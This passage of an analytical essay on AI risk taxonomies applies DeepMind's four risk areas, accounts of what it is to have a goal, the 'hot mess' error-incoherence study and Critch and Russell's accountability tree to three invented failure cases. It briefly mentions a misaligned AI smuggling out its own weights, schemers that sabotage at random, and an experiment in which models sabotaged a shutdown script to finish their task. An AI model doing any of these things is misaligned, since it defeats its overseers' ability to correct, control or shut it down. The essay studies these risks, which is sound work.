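Shah and colleagues warn that this is not a categorisation, because the areas overlap and do not cover every risk. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which would be both misalignment and misuse. In episode 45 of AXRP, Filan (2025) raised a similar overlap with Samuel Albanie, a co-author of the paper. Albanie agreed that the areas do not form a clean categorisation and said that they are mainly useful for organising countermeasures.

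Under these short definitions, the grid case and the shared-model case appear to be mistakes, because the forecaster did not know the wind would drop and the classifier did not know it was locking doctors out of their records. The market case appears to be structural. The paper's own example of a mistake, an overloaded transmission line, also involves a power grid.

### What a system "knows"

Two of these placements are doubtful because Shah and colleagues use a notion of knowledge that they describe in a footnote as "very expansive". It includes a bias that a model has learned as a kind of instinct, and cases in which training has led a model to "honestly believe" that a harmful action is good and the developer is wrong about it. They explain that "knowingly" is shorthand for a more precise definition later in the paper.

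Under the precise definition, a system's behaviour is misaligned if it does harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the designers would not approve of. An intrinsic reason is any factor that the system could in principle predict, so it has to lie in the system or its training. The system need not be able to put the factor into words. It is enough that researchers could train a probe, a small model that reads a larger model's internal activity, to predict it. Intrinsic reasons come either from incorrect training inputs, such as bad data or a bad reward, or from flawed "cognition" in the model that has some other origin.

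An extrinsic reason lies in the surroundings. The paper's example is a system that tells a normally funny joke about death to a user who is at a funeral. Nobody told the system about the funeral, so the joke is a mistake.

Shah and colleagues' first example of misalignment is software that disproportionately rejects loan applications from minority groups. They list it among models with short-horizon goals, but the only intrinsic reason they give is that some part of the model changes its evaluation according to the applicant's protected status, which a scoring model can do without having a goal.

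The login classifier closely resembles the loan software. It accepts or rejects people, and does so badly because somebody put wrong labels into its training data. Shah and colleagues list training data among the inputs that can be incorrect, so the shared-model case is misalignment by their precise definition. They also hold that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment for specific inputs, whereas the other areas require looking at how people have deployed it. Someone who knew nothing about hospitals could have run the update on a hundred genuine login requests with correct labels and seen it reject nearly all of them.

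In ordinary English, it is very odd to say that this classifier knowingly caused harm. It "knew" only in the sense that its training data contained the cause of its errors, which the developer's staff had failed to notice there. Readers will put the case under mistakes if they rely on the short definition, but under misalignment if they follow the footnote.

The blackout is harder to classify. If no measurement of the unusual weather front ever reached the forecasting model, the reason for the error was extrinsic, and the blackout is a mistake like the joke at the funeral. But if the model had the measurements and still made a wrong forecast because its developers had trained it only to keep its average error on past weather small, then the training process was part of the reason. Shah and colleagues count flawed beliefs as a source of misalignment, but they also attribute mistakes to "a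 lack of capabilities or information". A model that extrapolates badly from unfamiliar data seems to have both a flawed belief and a lack of capability, and the paper gives no rule for choosing between them.

The areas exist to organise countermeasures, so one way to classify the two cases is to ask which countermeasure would have worked. The paper proposes informed oversight against misalignment, in which an overseer learns everything the AI system "knew" when it produced an output and then correctly decides whether to endorse it. That would have caught the login classifier, because a person who saw the details of a few dozen genuine requests would not have endorsed rejecting them. It might well have failed with the forecaster, because an overseer with the same measurements, and no more experience of such fronts than the model, could easily have endorsed the forecast of strong wind. Shah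 and colleagues acknowledge that informed oversight does not help with harmful side effects that a system did not know about. By this standard, the shared-model case belongs with misalignment and the grid case with mistakes.

The dispatch program differs from the earlier cases because it had no training process and followed rules its supplier had written. Shah and colleagues describe a related danger when AI systems divide a problem into parts. A system that combines the partial answers may lack information about how the other systems reached them, much as managers before the Challenger space shuttle disaster did not take low-level concerns seriously enough. The dispatch program received a forecast but no information indicating that it deserved less trust than yesterday's.

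Two shorter summaries of the same scheme classify the cases differently again. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the company's blog post about the paper, writes "accidents" where the paper has "mistakes" and defines misalignment as the pursuit of "a goal that is different from human intentions". A classifier without a goal cannot meet that definition, so the shared-model case becomes an accident. On the same day, Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) described misalignment as cases "where the AI takes action its programmers didn't intend", which leaves out both knowledge and goals. No programmer intended the classifier to reject everybody or the forecaster to be wrong by so much, so both cases become misalignment.

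### The market case and the limits of the scheme

The market case fits the short definition of structural risk very well, because no firm could have prevented the crash alone. But Shah and colleagues reserve the term for slow causes, and the crash took only seven minutes. The best way to place the case is probably to treat the real cause as the years in which firms adopted such programs while the exchanges had no common halt, though this classifies only the build-up and not the crash itself.

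The seven-minute market case does not fit the paper's definition of a mistake well either. A mistake in the paper's sense comes from one system, through a sequence of outputs short enough that the wider social and technical context stays roughly constant. In the market case, the context changed from one minute to the next, and the programs' own orders were changing it.

Albanie conceded a gap of this kind in his conversation with Filan. They were discussing AI systems that ask other AI systems for dangerous information when Albanie mentioned harm that builds up piecemeal across many actors. "We're not explicitly handling that in this approach," he said. His description also fits forty trading firms, though he was not talking about markets.

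In *On Google's Safety Plan*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the four areas "kind of a taxonomy of fault". On this view, users are at fault for misuse, the AI is at fault for misalignment (on purpose) and mistakes (by accident), and nobody is at fault for structural risks. Google's paper does not say the scheme is meant to assign fault, and Mowshowitz himself warned that fault is a poor guide to causes.

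He also suggested that if another AI makes yours go wrong, the risk is structural. By that rule, the dispatch program's failure in the grid case would be structural, because the forecaster's error caused it. Under the paper's definition, the failure is not structural, because a better forecaster alone would have prevented the blackout.

Another omission, which thezvi points out, matters more for these cases. Sometimes an AI system does what a person asked, and the person was wrong to ask for it. The scheme covers only mistakes made by the AI system, but here the supplier of the dispatch program wrote rules with no reserve, and each trading firm set a loss limit without considering what would happen if every other firm had one too.

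### Are mistakes too weak to cause severe harm?

How a case is classified affects whether the paper covers it, because Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment and leave mistakes and structural risks out of scope. They leave out structural risks because each needs its own remedy and often new institutions, which a developer cannot supply. They leave out mistakes because they expect mistakes to cause severe harm much less often than misuse or misalignment. For mistakes, they rely on existing defences against attackers and on ordinary safety engineering, which they expect to work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. Similarly, thezvi thinks that because a mistake involves no intelligent adversary, it is a problem like any other, which people can solve with the AI's help.

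The weak point in the argument is the comparison with human mistakes. Many precautions against human error depend on a second person having time to look, and in the grid case the second person had five minutes. Shah and colleagues observe that just automating what humans can already do, at much greater scale and speed, could have results qualitatively beyond what humans accomplish. They also expect supervision to become harder at machine speed. But they don't account for either point in their argument about mistakes.

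The other difference is copying. Suppose a thousand organisations each check logins with their own system, and each system fails independently on one day in a thousand. On average, one organisation fails each day and can get help from the others. Ten or more fail together about once in ten million days. Now suppose all thousand use copies of one model, which also fails on one day in a thousand. The average failure rate is the same, but all thousand organisations now fail on the same day. A hospital that planned to send its patients to the next hospital could not rely on that plan, because the next hospital's system would be down too.

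The argument about defences against attackers is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the login classifier was itself such a defence and erred by defending too much.

A good reply is that the three test cases, though disasters, fall far short of the paper's bar for severe harm. Shah and colleagues admit that their confidence about human mistakes partly reflects how high that bar is. Speed and copying also make misalignment worse. If a thousand copies of a system can make the same mistake within an hour, a thousand misaligned copies can do deliberate damage just as fast, and they can choose the worst moment for it. So mistakes may become more dangerous than they used to be but remain less dangerous than misalignment.

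Some of the countermeasures in the paper do not depend on a human reacting quickly. A "shield" is a separate system that checks whether an AI system's action is safe before it is carried out, and it can work as fast as the system it guards. Engineers used one, among other precautions, when they let an AI system control the cooling of a data centre. Staged deployment, the strategy used for self-driving cars, means testing a system in settings with progressively higher stakes. The paper also recommends keeping AI out of situations where a few wrong actions could cause severe harm, and notes that the leaders of the United States and China have affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

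A shield that refused to switch off the last reserve stations would have saved the grid. Releasing the login update to a hundred services before the rest would have limited the shared-model failure to those hundred. A staged release would also have helped against attackers, since someone who had broken into the developer's update system might have sent out the same kind of update. The reply therefore succeeds in the grid and login cases, and the speed and number of the copies are reasons to insist on these precautions rather than to expect them to fail.

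It does not work for the market case. A shield on one trading program would have detected no problem with an order to sell some shares in a falling market. Only a shield covering all the exchanges could have detected the danger, and no developer can install one.

The argument also holds only if people continue to apply safety engineering to AI systems. Shah and colleagues make their exception for military uses partly because competition there might lead to deployment despite the risks. In a December 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Shah said that the bigger challenge in AI safety is getting things done within the competing constraints of a frontier AI company, rather than working out what to do. The interview was mainly about misalignment, but a developer who skips the trial on a hundred services to release an update sooner is under much the same kind of pressure.

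## Can a system that has no goal be misaligned?

Christiano's definition of alignment depends on what a system is trying to do, and Google DeepMind's blog post defines misalignment as the pursuit of a goal that differs from human intentions. Applying either definition to a wind forecaster requires first deciding what counts as having a goal. Under the simple test that separates a navigation program from a lamp on a timer, a system has a goal if an outcome explains its behaviour and the behaviour adapts to reach that outcome. Philosophers and computer scientists have developed each of these two criteria into a separate account of goals, and the two accounts sometimes classify the same system differently.

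### Two accounts of having a goal

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as its makers designed it, as when people expect an alarm clock to ring. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. Most people who play against a chess computer could not trace its code, but they can predict quite well that it will capture an undefended queen. Dennett held that a thing has beliefs and desires if this strategy reliably predicts its behaviour, and that there is no deeper fact about whether it has them.

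Dennett argued that saying a lectern wants to stay where it is adds nothing, because we could already predict that it would not move. He was responding to the worry that the strategy works for anything, since the lectern will indeed stay where it is.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns Dennett's idea that reasons move an agent into an experiment. It defines an agent as anything that would change its policy, the rule that connects what it observes with what it does, if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is very good at stopping the water, but it is not an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

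Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, and the mouse ends up where it meant to go three times in four. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it heads left, with probability 0.3. If an experimenter then makes the ice so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three times in four, heading left gives the better chance, 0.7. A mouse that has had time to learn about the new ice will head left to end up on the right, but a clockwork mouse will keep heading right.

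Kenton and colleagues represent this by adding a second layer to an ordinary causal diagram. The diagram shows the mouse's move, position and reward, and also the rule behind each: how the mouse decides, how slippery the ice is and where the cheese tends to be. If a change in the ice or the cheese changes how the mouse decides, the mouse is an agent and the reward is its goal. The mouse must be able to learn of the change before it settles on a policy, so secretly moving the cheese afterward would not test whether the mouse is an agent.

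### The forecaster and the trading program

The forecaster in the grid case fits both accounts poorly. Treating it as wanting to be right about the wind would correctly predict a forecast close to the truth on most evenings, but so would knowing that it was a well-made forecaster. The intentional stance does worse on the evening of the blackout, because something that wanted to be right ought to have hedged when it met an unfamiliar weather front. Predicting its confident forecast of strong wind requires knowing how the software firm trained the model, which means taking the design stance.

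The forecaster is not an agent under the causal test. If the grid company had reversed the dispatch program, so that a forecast of strong wind switched power stations on, the forecaster would have produced the same number, as it would if nobody had read it. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about a thermostat by itself, because the existing thermostat would work as before if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room.

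Kenton and colleagues add, however, that the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewired heater. They regard this as an insight, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. The forecasting firm would likewise have trained a different model if its customers had paid for accuracy in storms instead of accuracy on average, so the firm and its forecaster together do have a goal, a small average error. But the blackout was not part of that goal, so even counting the firm as part of the system, nobody and nothing was pursuing the disaster in the grid case.

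A trading program is harder to classify. Suppose one of the forty firms in the market case retrains its program every night on the day's profit. An exchange then introduces a fee that makes rapid selling unprofitable, and after a few nights the program sells more slowly. The program and its retraining together pass the causal test, but the policy is fixed during the trading day. Kenton and colleagues draw this distinction for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because it no longer adapts after training.

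The answer therefore depends on the period one looks at. Over a month, the program is part of something that pursues profit, while over the seven minutes of the crash it may be no more of an agent than the thermostat. Whether it counts as an agent during the crash depends largely on how it switches to another exchange when the first one closes. If a programmer wrote "when exchange A is closed, use B", the program is following a fixed rule and would go to B even if selling there made its losses worse. If the program calculates from current information where an order would limit losses most, it can adapt within the day, as a navigation program does when it learns of a closed bridge. Some language model agents are probably of the second kind, since they may act differently, without any retraining, when a user tells them in a prompt that a tool now works differently.

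Dennett's account depends less on such details. A trader can usually predict a rival's program well by assuming that it wants to avoid losses, however its programmers achieved that. On either account, the program has at most a limited goal concerning one firm's money.

### Does a market have a goal?

The market as a whole behaved a little as if it had a purpose. When the largest exchange halted trading, the selling moved to smaller exchanges and prices continued to fall. One definition that Kenton and colleagues review is Flint's "optimising system", a part of the universe that "moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations". A market full of programs that sell when prices dip might well move towards collapse from many starting points, whichever fund made the first large sale. It could therefore count as optimising for a crash under Flint's definition, which would probably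 also cover a steep slope of loose snow.

The causal test gives a different answer. If the two banks had held enough cash to survive the fall in share prices, the programs would have sold just as many shares. If only prices on one small exchange had mattered to the banks, the orders would not have moved there for that reason. Nothing in the market adapted to bring the banks down. Any adaptation happened inside individual firms and served to limit their own losses.

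Perhaps a market could still have goals as a group, just as people say a company wants to expand. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit describe an agent as something that has representations of its surroundings, has motivations about how those surroundings should be, and can act on the two together. None of this requires a brain, so a company or a court can qualify. But a group's attitudes have to be consistent with one another, and adding up its members' attitudes may not achieve that.

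Suppose three directors of an investment firm agree to sell if, and only if, prices will fall and the firm would lose heavily in a fall. The first director believes both premises, the second believes only that prices will fall, and the third believes only that the firm would lose heavily. If the board votes on each premise and on whether to sell, a majority accepts both premises but rejects selling, which only the first director favours. List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure that meets a few modest conditions can rule out such contradictions in every case. To act as an agent, a group therefore needs some organisation, such as a rule that the board votes on the premises and then accepts what follows. Under that rule the firm would sell even though two of its three directors were against it, which is one reason to regard the decision as the firm's own.

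An investment firm with a board and a risk desk could meet these conditions, but the forty firms together do not. The market as a whole does not act to restore any particular level of prices, so it has no motivation. It arguably has something like a representation of the world, because prices combine what many traders know. But the firms have no procedure for recognising that their joint selling was ruining them and deciding to stop. A common authority with the power to halt every exchange might have been a group agent, but the exchanges had not set one up, which is partly why the crash went so far.

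### Failure without any consistent goal

If misalignment means having the wrong goal, none of the three cases involves misalignment. Some researchers use the word more broadly. In a 2023 essay, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher who is now at Anthropic, argued that an AI system can be misaligned either by narrowly pursuing the wrong goal or by pursuing no consistent goal. He thought the second more likely in practice and compared its dangers to industrial accidents. He also proposed a "hot mess theory of intelligence", according to which more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

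His evidence was a small survey, which *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) later described again. Four people drew up lists of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and institutions, 60 entities in all. Five others ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six more ranked it by coherence. Within each category, the entities that ranked higher in intelligence generally ranked lower in coherence.

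The question about coherence combined several things, including how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity undermines itself, and these do not always go together. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical LessWrong post by RobertM, suggested that a more intelligent being can skilfully pursue more complicated, largely unrelated goals. Such a being would score low on coherence because it had many goals, so a low score does not show that a system has none. A system with low coherence is not necessarily harmless either. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* quotes Sohl-Dickstein's own suggestion that effective capability is roughly total capability multiplied by the fraction applied coherently. By that formula, a system with ten times the capability and half the coherence would be five times as effective.

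### Bias, variance and a target of 100

Hägele and colleagues, among them Sohl-Dickstein, replaced these opinions with a measurement. They run a model many times on the same task and compare the results with a known target. Statisticians have long divided the average squared error of such results into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the target. Variance is the average squared distance of the single results from their own average. The "error incoherence" of the model is then the share of the error that comes from variance:

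Error incoherence = Variance / Error

For a whole set of questions, the measure is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors, and it always lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a region's wind farms will produce 100 megawatts, and someone runs a forecaster many times on the same weather data. The table shows three patterns the forecasts could follow.

| Forecasts | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
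|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 120 | 120 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| Half 80, half 120 | 100 | 0 | 400 | 400 | 1 |
| Half 100, half 140 | 120 | 400 | 400 | 800 | 0.5 |

The first two forecasters are equally bad on average, but they are at opposite ends of the error incoherence scale. In their blog post on the paper, Hägele and colleagues compare an incoherence of 0 to the classic danger of a misaligned system and describe a value of 1 as the hot mess. But a forecaster that always gives 120 may just be miscalibrated, perhaps because somebody entered the wrong turbine height. It has no goal on either Dennett's account or the causal one, so consistent error does not show that a system has a goal.

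Inconsistent error does not rule out a goal, either. An agent that wanted to unbalance the grid could alternate between 80 and 120, and its error incoherence would be 1. Error incoherence also depends on what we measure. If we record the size of each miss instead of the forecast itself, the alternating forecaster's value is 20 every time, against a target of 0. The bias squared is then 400 and the variance is 0, so the same behaviour has an error incoherence of 0.

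Similarly, harm that occurs rarely gets a high incoherence score. Suppose a system causes harm in a share *q* of its runs. If harm counts as 1 and no harm as 0, the error is *q*, the squared bias is *q*² and the variance is *q*(1 − *q*), so the error incoherence is 1 − *q*. A saboteur that strikes at random in one run out of ten would score 0.9. One of the paper's authors, replying to RobertM, wrote that a deceptive schemer "maps cleanly onto bias-dominated failures" because it consistently achieves an outcome nobody wanted. That is correct for a schemer that reacts to a cue in its instructions, since repeated runs with the same cue would all go wrong. But the error of a schemer that acts rarely and at random would be mostly variance.

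### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They did the research in the summer of 2025, and developers have released much more capable models since. The tasks included difficult science questions (from the GPQA benchmark), general knowledge questions (from MMLU), and 500 problems from SWE-bench, in which a model has to repair real software and passes or fails a set of tests. The models also answered questions on topics such as self-preservation and whether they would accept changes to their objectives. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the multiple-choice questions, they adapted the formula to use the probabilities that a model assigns to each option, and they found much the same pattern with other versions of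 the formula.

Their most robust finding is that, on every kind of task, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Longer tasks also tend to be harder, so for each science question they compared a model's answers that used more reasoning than the median with those that used less. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but error incoherence was substantially higher in the group with more reasoning. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 a multiple-choice question about being disconnected, an example they picked for its high variance, it switched between the two answers almost every time.

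The results on model size are mixed. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern. Meta's Llama 3 was an exception on the hardest general knowledge questions.

Averaging several answers reduced the inconsistency. o4-mini answered each science question 320 times, and its answers were averaged in groups of up to 32. Averaging divided the variance by the number of answers in the group, as theory predicts, but left the bias unchanged. In the third row of the table, averaging four forecasts at a time would cut the variance from 400 to 100 and the error incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2, but the average forecast would still be 20 megawatts too high. Averaging is often impractical for a system that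 acts in the world, because a dispatch program cannot repeat the shutdown of four power stations and average the results. A larger reasoning budget also lowered error incoherence slightly, except in Claude Sonnet 4, but error incoherence rose by much more when models spontaneously reasoned for longer.

These results allow some conclusions about how models fail, but it is hard to tell how large most of the effects are because the published text reports them as trends in charts. Hägele and colleagues did not study the mechanism, but they offer a general reason to expect inconsistency. A language model produces a long sequence of steps in which small deviations tend to accumulate, and only a few of the possible systems of this kind steadily optimise anything. RobertM answered that only a few possible systems write grammatical English, yet developers have built them by training for it. A co-author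 accepted the comparison and replied that this was the point, because every useful property takes hard work.

### A model trained to imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also built a small test case where they knew the goal exactly. They took a bowl-shaped mathematical function of four variables, steeper in some directions than in others, and wrote a simple program that moves step by step towards the bottom. The program produced 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each. They trained small language models, ranging from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to predict the program's next step from its current position. Finally, they let each model take 2,048 steps of its own from 4,096 starting points and measured where it ended up.

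Larger models got closer to the bottom, and their bias fell much faster than their variance, so a growing share of the remaining error was inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learn the correct objective faster than they learn to carry out long sequences of actions reliably. If large AI systems develop in the same way, a very capable system's failures will more often come from carrying out the right task unreliably than from carrying out the wrong task well.

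This result should be read cautiously for two reasons. First, the models always chose the most likely next step, so every run from a given starting point came out the same, and the variance describes differences between starting points, not between repeated attempts. Second, RobertM objects that bias from a lack of ability is different from bias that reflects a tendency to pursue something else. The smallest models in this experiment stop short of the bottom because they cannot follow the path, not because they tend toward some other point. The miscalibrated wind forecaster's bias also comes from a lack of ability.

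### Critics and later evidence

RobertM mainly objects that the paper gives an ordinary word a technical meaning, then draws conclusions that depend on the ordinary one. A model whose bias is a millionth and whose variance is a thousandth has an error incoherence of almost 1, although it is rarely wrong. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent. One of the authors accepted the second example, but thought the first model would still be safer because any unwanted goal it pursued would differ from one run to the next. In another reply, the authors conceded that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. They revised the blog post, and the paper now uses the term "error-incoherence".

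The two sides also disagree about the effect of model size. RobertM thinks that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. The author who replied pointed to three settings, two of which show a clear rise in incoherence with intelligence. Those two are the survey of opinions and the miniature optimiser. The third, the only one with actual language models, had mixed results, so RobertM's argument is stronger here.

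The finding about length has held up better, though its explanation is unsettled. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that longer chains of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers to a question, in which case the scatter would come from the questions and not the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes that the figure combines different failures: a model may lose track of an early instruction, fail to look for needed information, or weigh everything correctly and still choose badly. Its author expects the first to dominate and proposes to test this by repeating the instruction just before the decision, but reports no results.

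Work on longer tasks gives some support to both the finding and the guess. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, describes a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had a "meltdown" in some runs and rarely recovered. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) analysed more than 3,100 attempts at long tasks and found that planning errors and forgetting were the main obstacles. Neither paper repeated the measurements of Hägele and colleagues, and as of October 2026 there appears to be no direct replication on newer models.

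The most substantial challenge so far is *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026). They argue that even a perfectly coherent agent may give different answers if a question is ambiguous or the agent does not care about the answer. In one earlier experiment, models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their work, which looked like self-preservation. The behaviour largely disappeared when other researchers made clear in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority. Graham and colleagues also re-analysed the raw data behind *The Hot Mess of AI* and report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend.

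For their own test, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions meant to leave little room for ambiguity or indifference, such as whether someone who has drunk four beers may drive home. They asked each model every question 20 times, and another model sorted the answers into incompatible positions. The answers from sixteen OpenAI and Anthropic models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. The sixteen included Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and the three commercial models that Hägele and colleagues had used. The result does not refute the finding about length, because the questions were short and most of the models answered with reasoning switched off or set low. Graham and colleagues add that their test does not prove these models coherent, and that their choice of questions may favour the models.

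### Industrial accidents without variance

Hägele and colleagues expect failures that consist mostly of bias to look like misalignment and failures that consist mostly of variance to look like industrial accidents. Their blog post's example of an industrial accident is an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down. The grid case and the shared-model case are industrial accidents too, but their errors are pure bias, even though neither system has a goal. If an engineer fed the same weather data into the forecaster a hundred times, it would forecast strong wind every time, and the login classifier would reject the same genuine user at every attempt.

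Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's average deviation from its training objective and that objective's deviation from what the developers intended. The login classifier reproduced its corrupted labels faithfully, so its bias is of the second kind. At least part of the forecaster's bias is too, because the firm trained it for a small average error when the grid needed protection from rare large ones. Hägele and colleagues worry that the second kind will dominate as models improve, since better models match their training objective more closely, even if it is the wrong one. Their experiments provide little evidence about this, because they chose tasks whose objectives they believed to be sound. They also needed tasks with a well-defined target, and it is not obvious what the target would be for a whole stock market.

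### Broad and narrow uses of the word

The title of *The Hot Mess of AI* includes the question of how misalignment grows with intelligence and complexity, which suggests that incoherent failure is a kind of misalignment. But the paper's opening illustration contrasts AI failure caused by misalignment with failure caused by incoherence. Sohl-Dickstein's earlier essay counted both as misalignment.

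One argument for the broad use is that people often cannot tell whether a goal caused a failure. The answer for the trading program depended on the period and on how a programmer had written one instruction. If "misaligned" applies only to systems with goals, investigators may have to settle a philosophical dispute before they can use the word. Under the broad use, they can start with the difference between what the system did and what people wanted.

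Researchers also already use "misaligned" for systems with no stable goal. Several groups have trained models on one kind of bad example, such as insecure code, and called them misaligned because they then behaved badly in many other situations. When Graham and colleagues asked the insecure-code model about goals its developers had not intended, it claimed in one answer to strive for maximum power and in another to want a better world. They take these contradictions as a warning that such models may reveal little about systems with coherent bad goals. A different model, trained on facts that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, was as likely to name Hitler when users asked who they themselves were as when they asked who the model was. Under the narrow use of the word, it is doubtful that either model is misaligned, which would surprise many of the people who study them.

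One argument against calling failures without goals "misalignment" is that good terms for them already exist. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats differences between repeated runs as a lack of consistency, one part of reliability. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether models' probability estimates fit together. It uses "instability" for answers that scatter around the correct relation when the wording changes, and "incoherence" for errors that persist under every wording. Hägele and colleagues use "incoherence" in almost the opposite sense. Adding "misalignment" would make results even harder to compare.

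A stronger argument for the narrow use starts from the causal test. An agent, as Kenton and colleagues define it, adapts when its actions stop having the effects they used to have. If engineers block one route to a bad outcome, a system that is pursuing that outcome may find another, so a precaution that worked in testing may fail later. The wind forecaster will never work around a rule that keeps some power stations in reserve, and the login classifier will never try to get past a staged release. People who design precautions need to know which kind of system they have, and they cannot learn this from the word "misaligned" if it covers both.

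This argument is weakest for the shared-model case. The classifier had no goal, but it failed because its training rewarded the wrong thing, a problem alignment researchers also study in systems that do have goals. Hägele and colleagues themselves conclude that research on badly specified objectives has become relatively more important. Someone who reserves "misalignment" for systems with goals can still say that the classifier's training objective was misspecified, which identifies the fault without implying that the model had a goal.

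Even the broad sense of "misalignment" has to be stretched to cover the market case. Each program did what its firm had specified, and only the combined result was contrary to what people wanted. *The Horizon Gap* cites an argument that misalignment can emerge from the interaction between agents rather than from any single agent's objective. In that sense the forty programs were misaligned as a group, although examining them one at a time would have revealed nothing to correct.

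## Where do taxonomies of accountability and cause place them?

No single trading program needed correcting, so it may be more useful to ask about the people who made the programs. *TASRA*, by computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, takes this approach and classifies societal harm by accountability.

Critch and Russell thought that most papers on such harm had concentrated on a single misaligned system, and they wanted a classification that left nothing out. They borrowed a method from safety engineers, who draw a "fault tree" by starting from the event they want to avoid and testing one condition at each branch. If the answers at every branch cover all possibilities, the end points, or leaves, do too. Their own tree starts from the condition that AI technology has caused harm on a societal scale, and it has five questions:

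1. Is a unified group, such as a company, a military or a social movement, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility".
2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, the harm is Type 2, "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, the harm is Type 3, "worse than expected".
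4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, the harm is Type 4, "willful indifference".
5. Were they acting mainly for a state? If not, the harm is Type 5, "criminal weaponization". If so, it is Type 6, "state weaponization".

Critch and Russell illustrate most of the types with invented stories. In one about an impact bigger than expected, a company generates artificial hate speech to test a filter, and the collection leaks to people who reuse its arguments. In one about an impact worse than expected, an email assistant suggests replies and explains them. Users send more of its replies when the explanations make them nervous, so it learns to make a large part of the population anxious and secretive. In the story about willful indifference, a company's automated testing finds that it gains users by creating problems only its own tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the company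 keeps putting off changing a profitable strategy. The examples for the two kinds of weaponization are delivery drones that criminals refit to carry explosives and armed drones that states use for mass killing.

### Following the cases down the tree

The shared-model case is the easiest to place. One developer trained the login classifier, and a developer that supplies hospitals and emergency call centres surely expects its product to matter to society. It did not expect the update to lock doctors out of their records, so the case falls under "worse than expected". If a tester had found the labelling error the day before the release and managers had released the update anyway to meet a deadline, the case would move to "willful indifference", even though the classifier and the locked accounts would be the same.

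If the tester had told nobody, the answer would be less clear. Critch and Russell ask what "the creators" expected, as though everyone in a company held a single view. They recognise that employees may detect a risk and still be unable to change anything while the company is making money. But they do not specify how many people, or how senior, must expect a risk before the company counts as expecting it.

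In the grid case, the classification depends on what counts as the AI technology. If it is the forecasting model, the software firm is its creator. If the firm thought it was selling a modest tool for saving fuel, the impact was bigger than expected. If it knew that a dispatch program would switch power stations on and off according to each forecast, it presumably expected a major impact, and the blackout was worse than expected. The technology could also be the forecasting model and the dispatch program together. Two suppliers made these parts and the grid company connected them, so perhaps no single group is primarily accountable for creating the combination, and the blackout would fall under diffusion of responsibility.

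The market case takes much less argument to place there, because many firms and vendors wrote the forty programs separately. The tree classifies it at the first question, before any question about expectations, so the case would stay where it is even if every risk desk had feared such a crash for years. A different fact about who wrote the programs would move it, as the table shows.

| Case | Type as described | Added fact | New type |
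|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Bigger or worse than expected, or diffusion of responsibility | The software firm had seen its model fail in storms, expected a blackout sooner or later and kept selling it | Willful indifference |
| Market | Diffusion of responsibility | One vendor wrote all forty programs and expected them to make markets safer | Worse than expected |
| Market | Diffusion of responsibility | That vendor had simulated the programs together and seen prices collapse | Willful indifference |
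| Shared model | Worse than expected | The classifier was a research prototype that its makers never expected hospitals to adopt | Bigger than expected |
| Shared model | Worse than expected | The developer was a front for extortionists who meant to lock the accounts | Criminal weaponization |
| Shared model | Worse than expected | The developer worked for a hostile state that meant to lock the accounts | State weaponization |

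### Harm without a single creator

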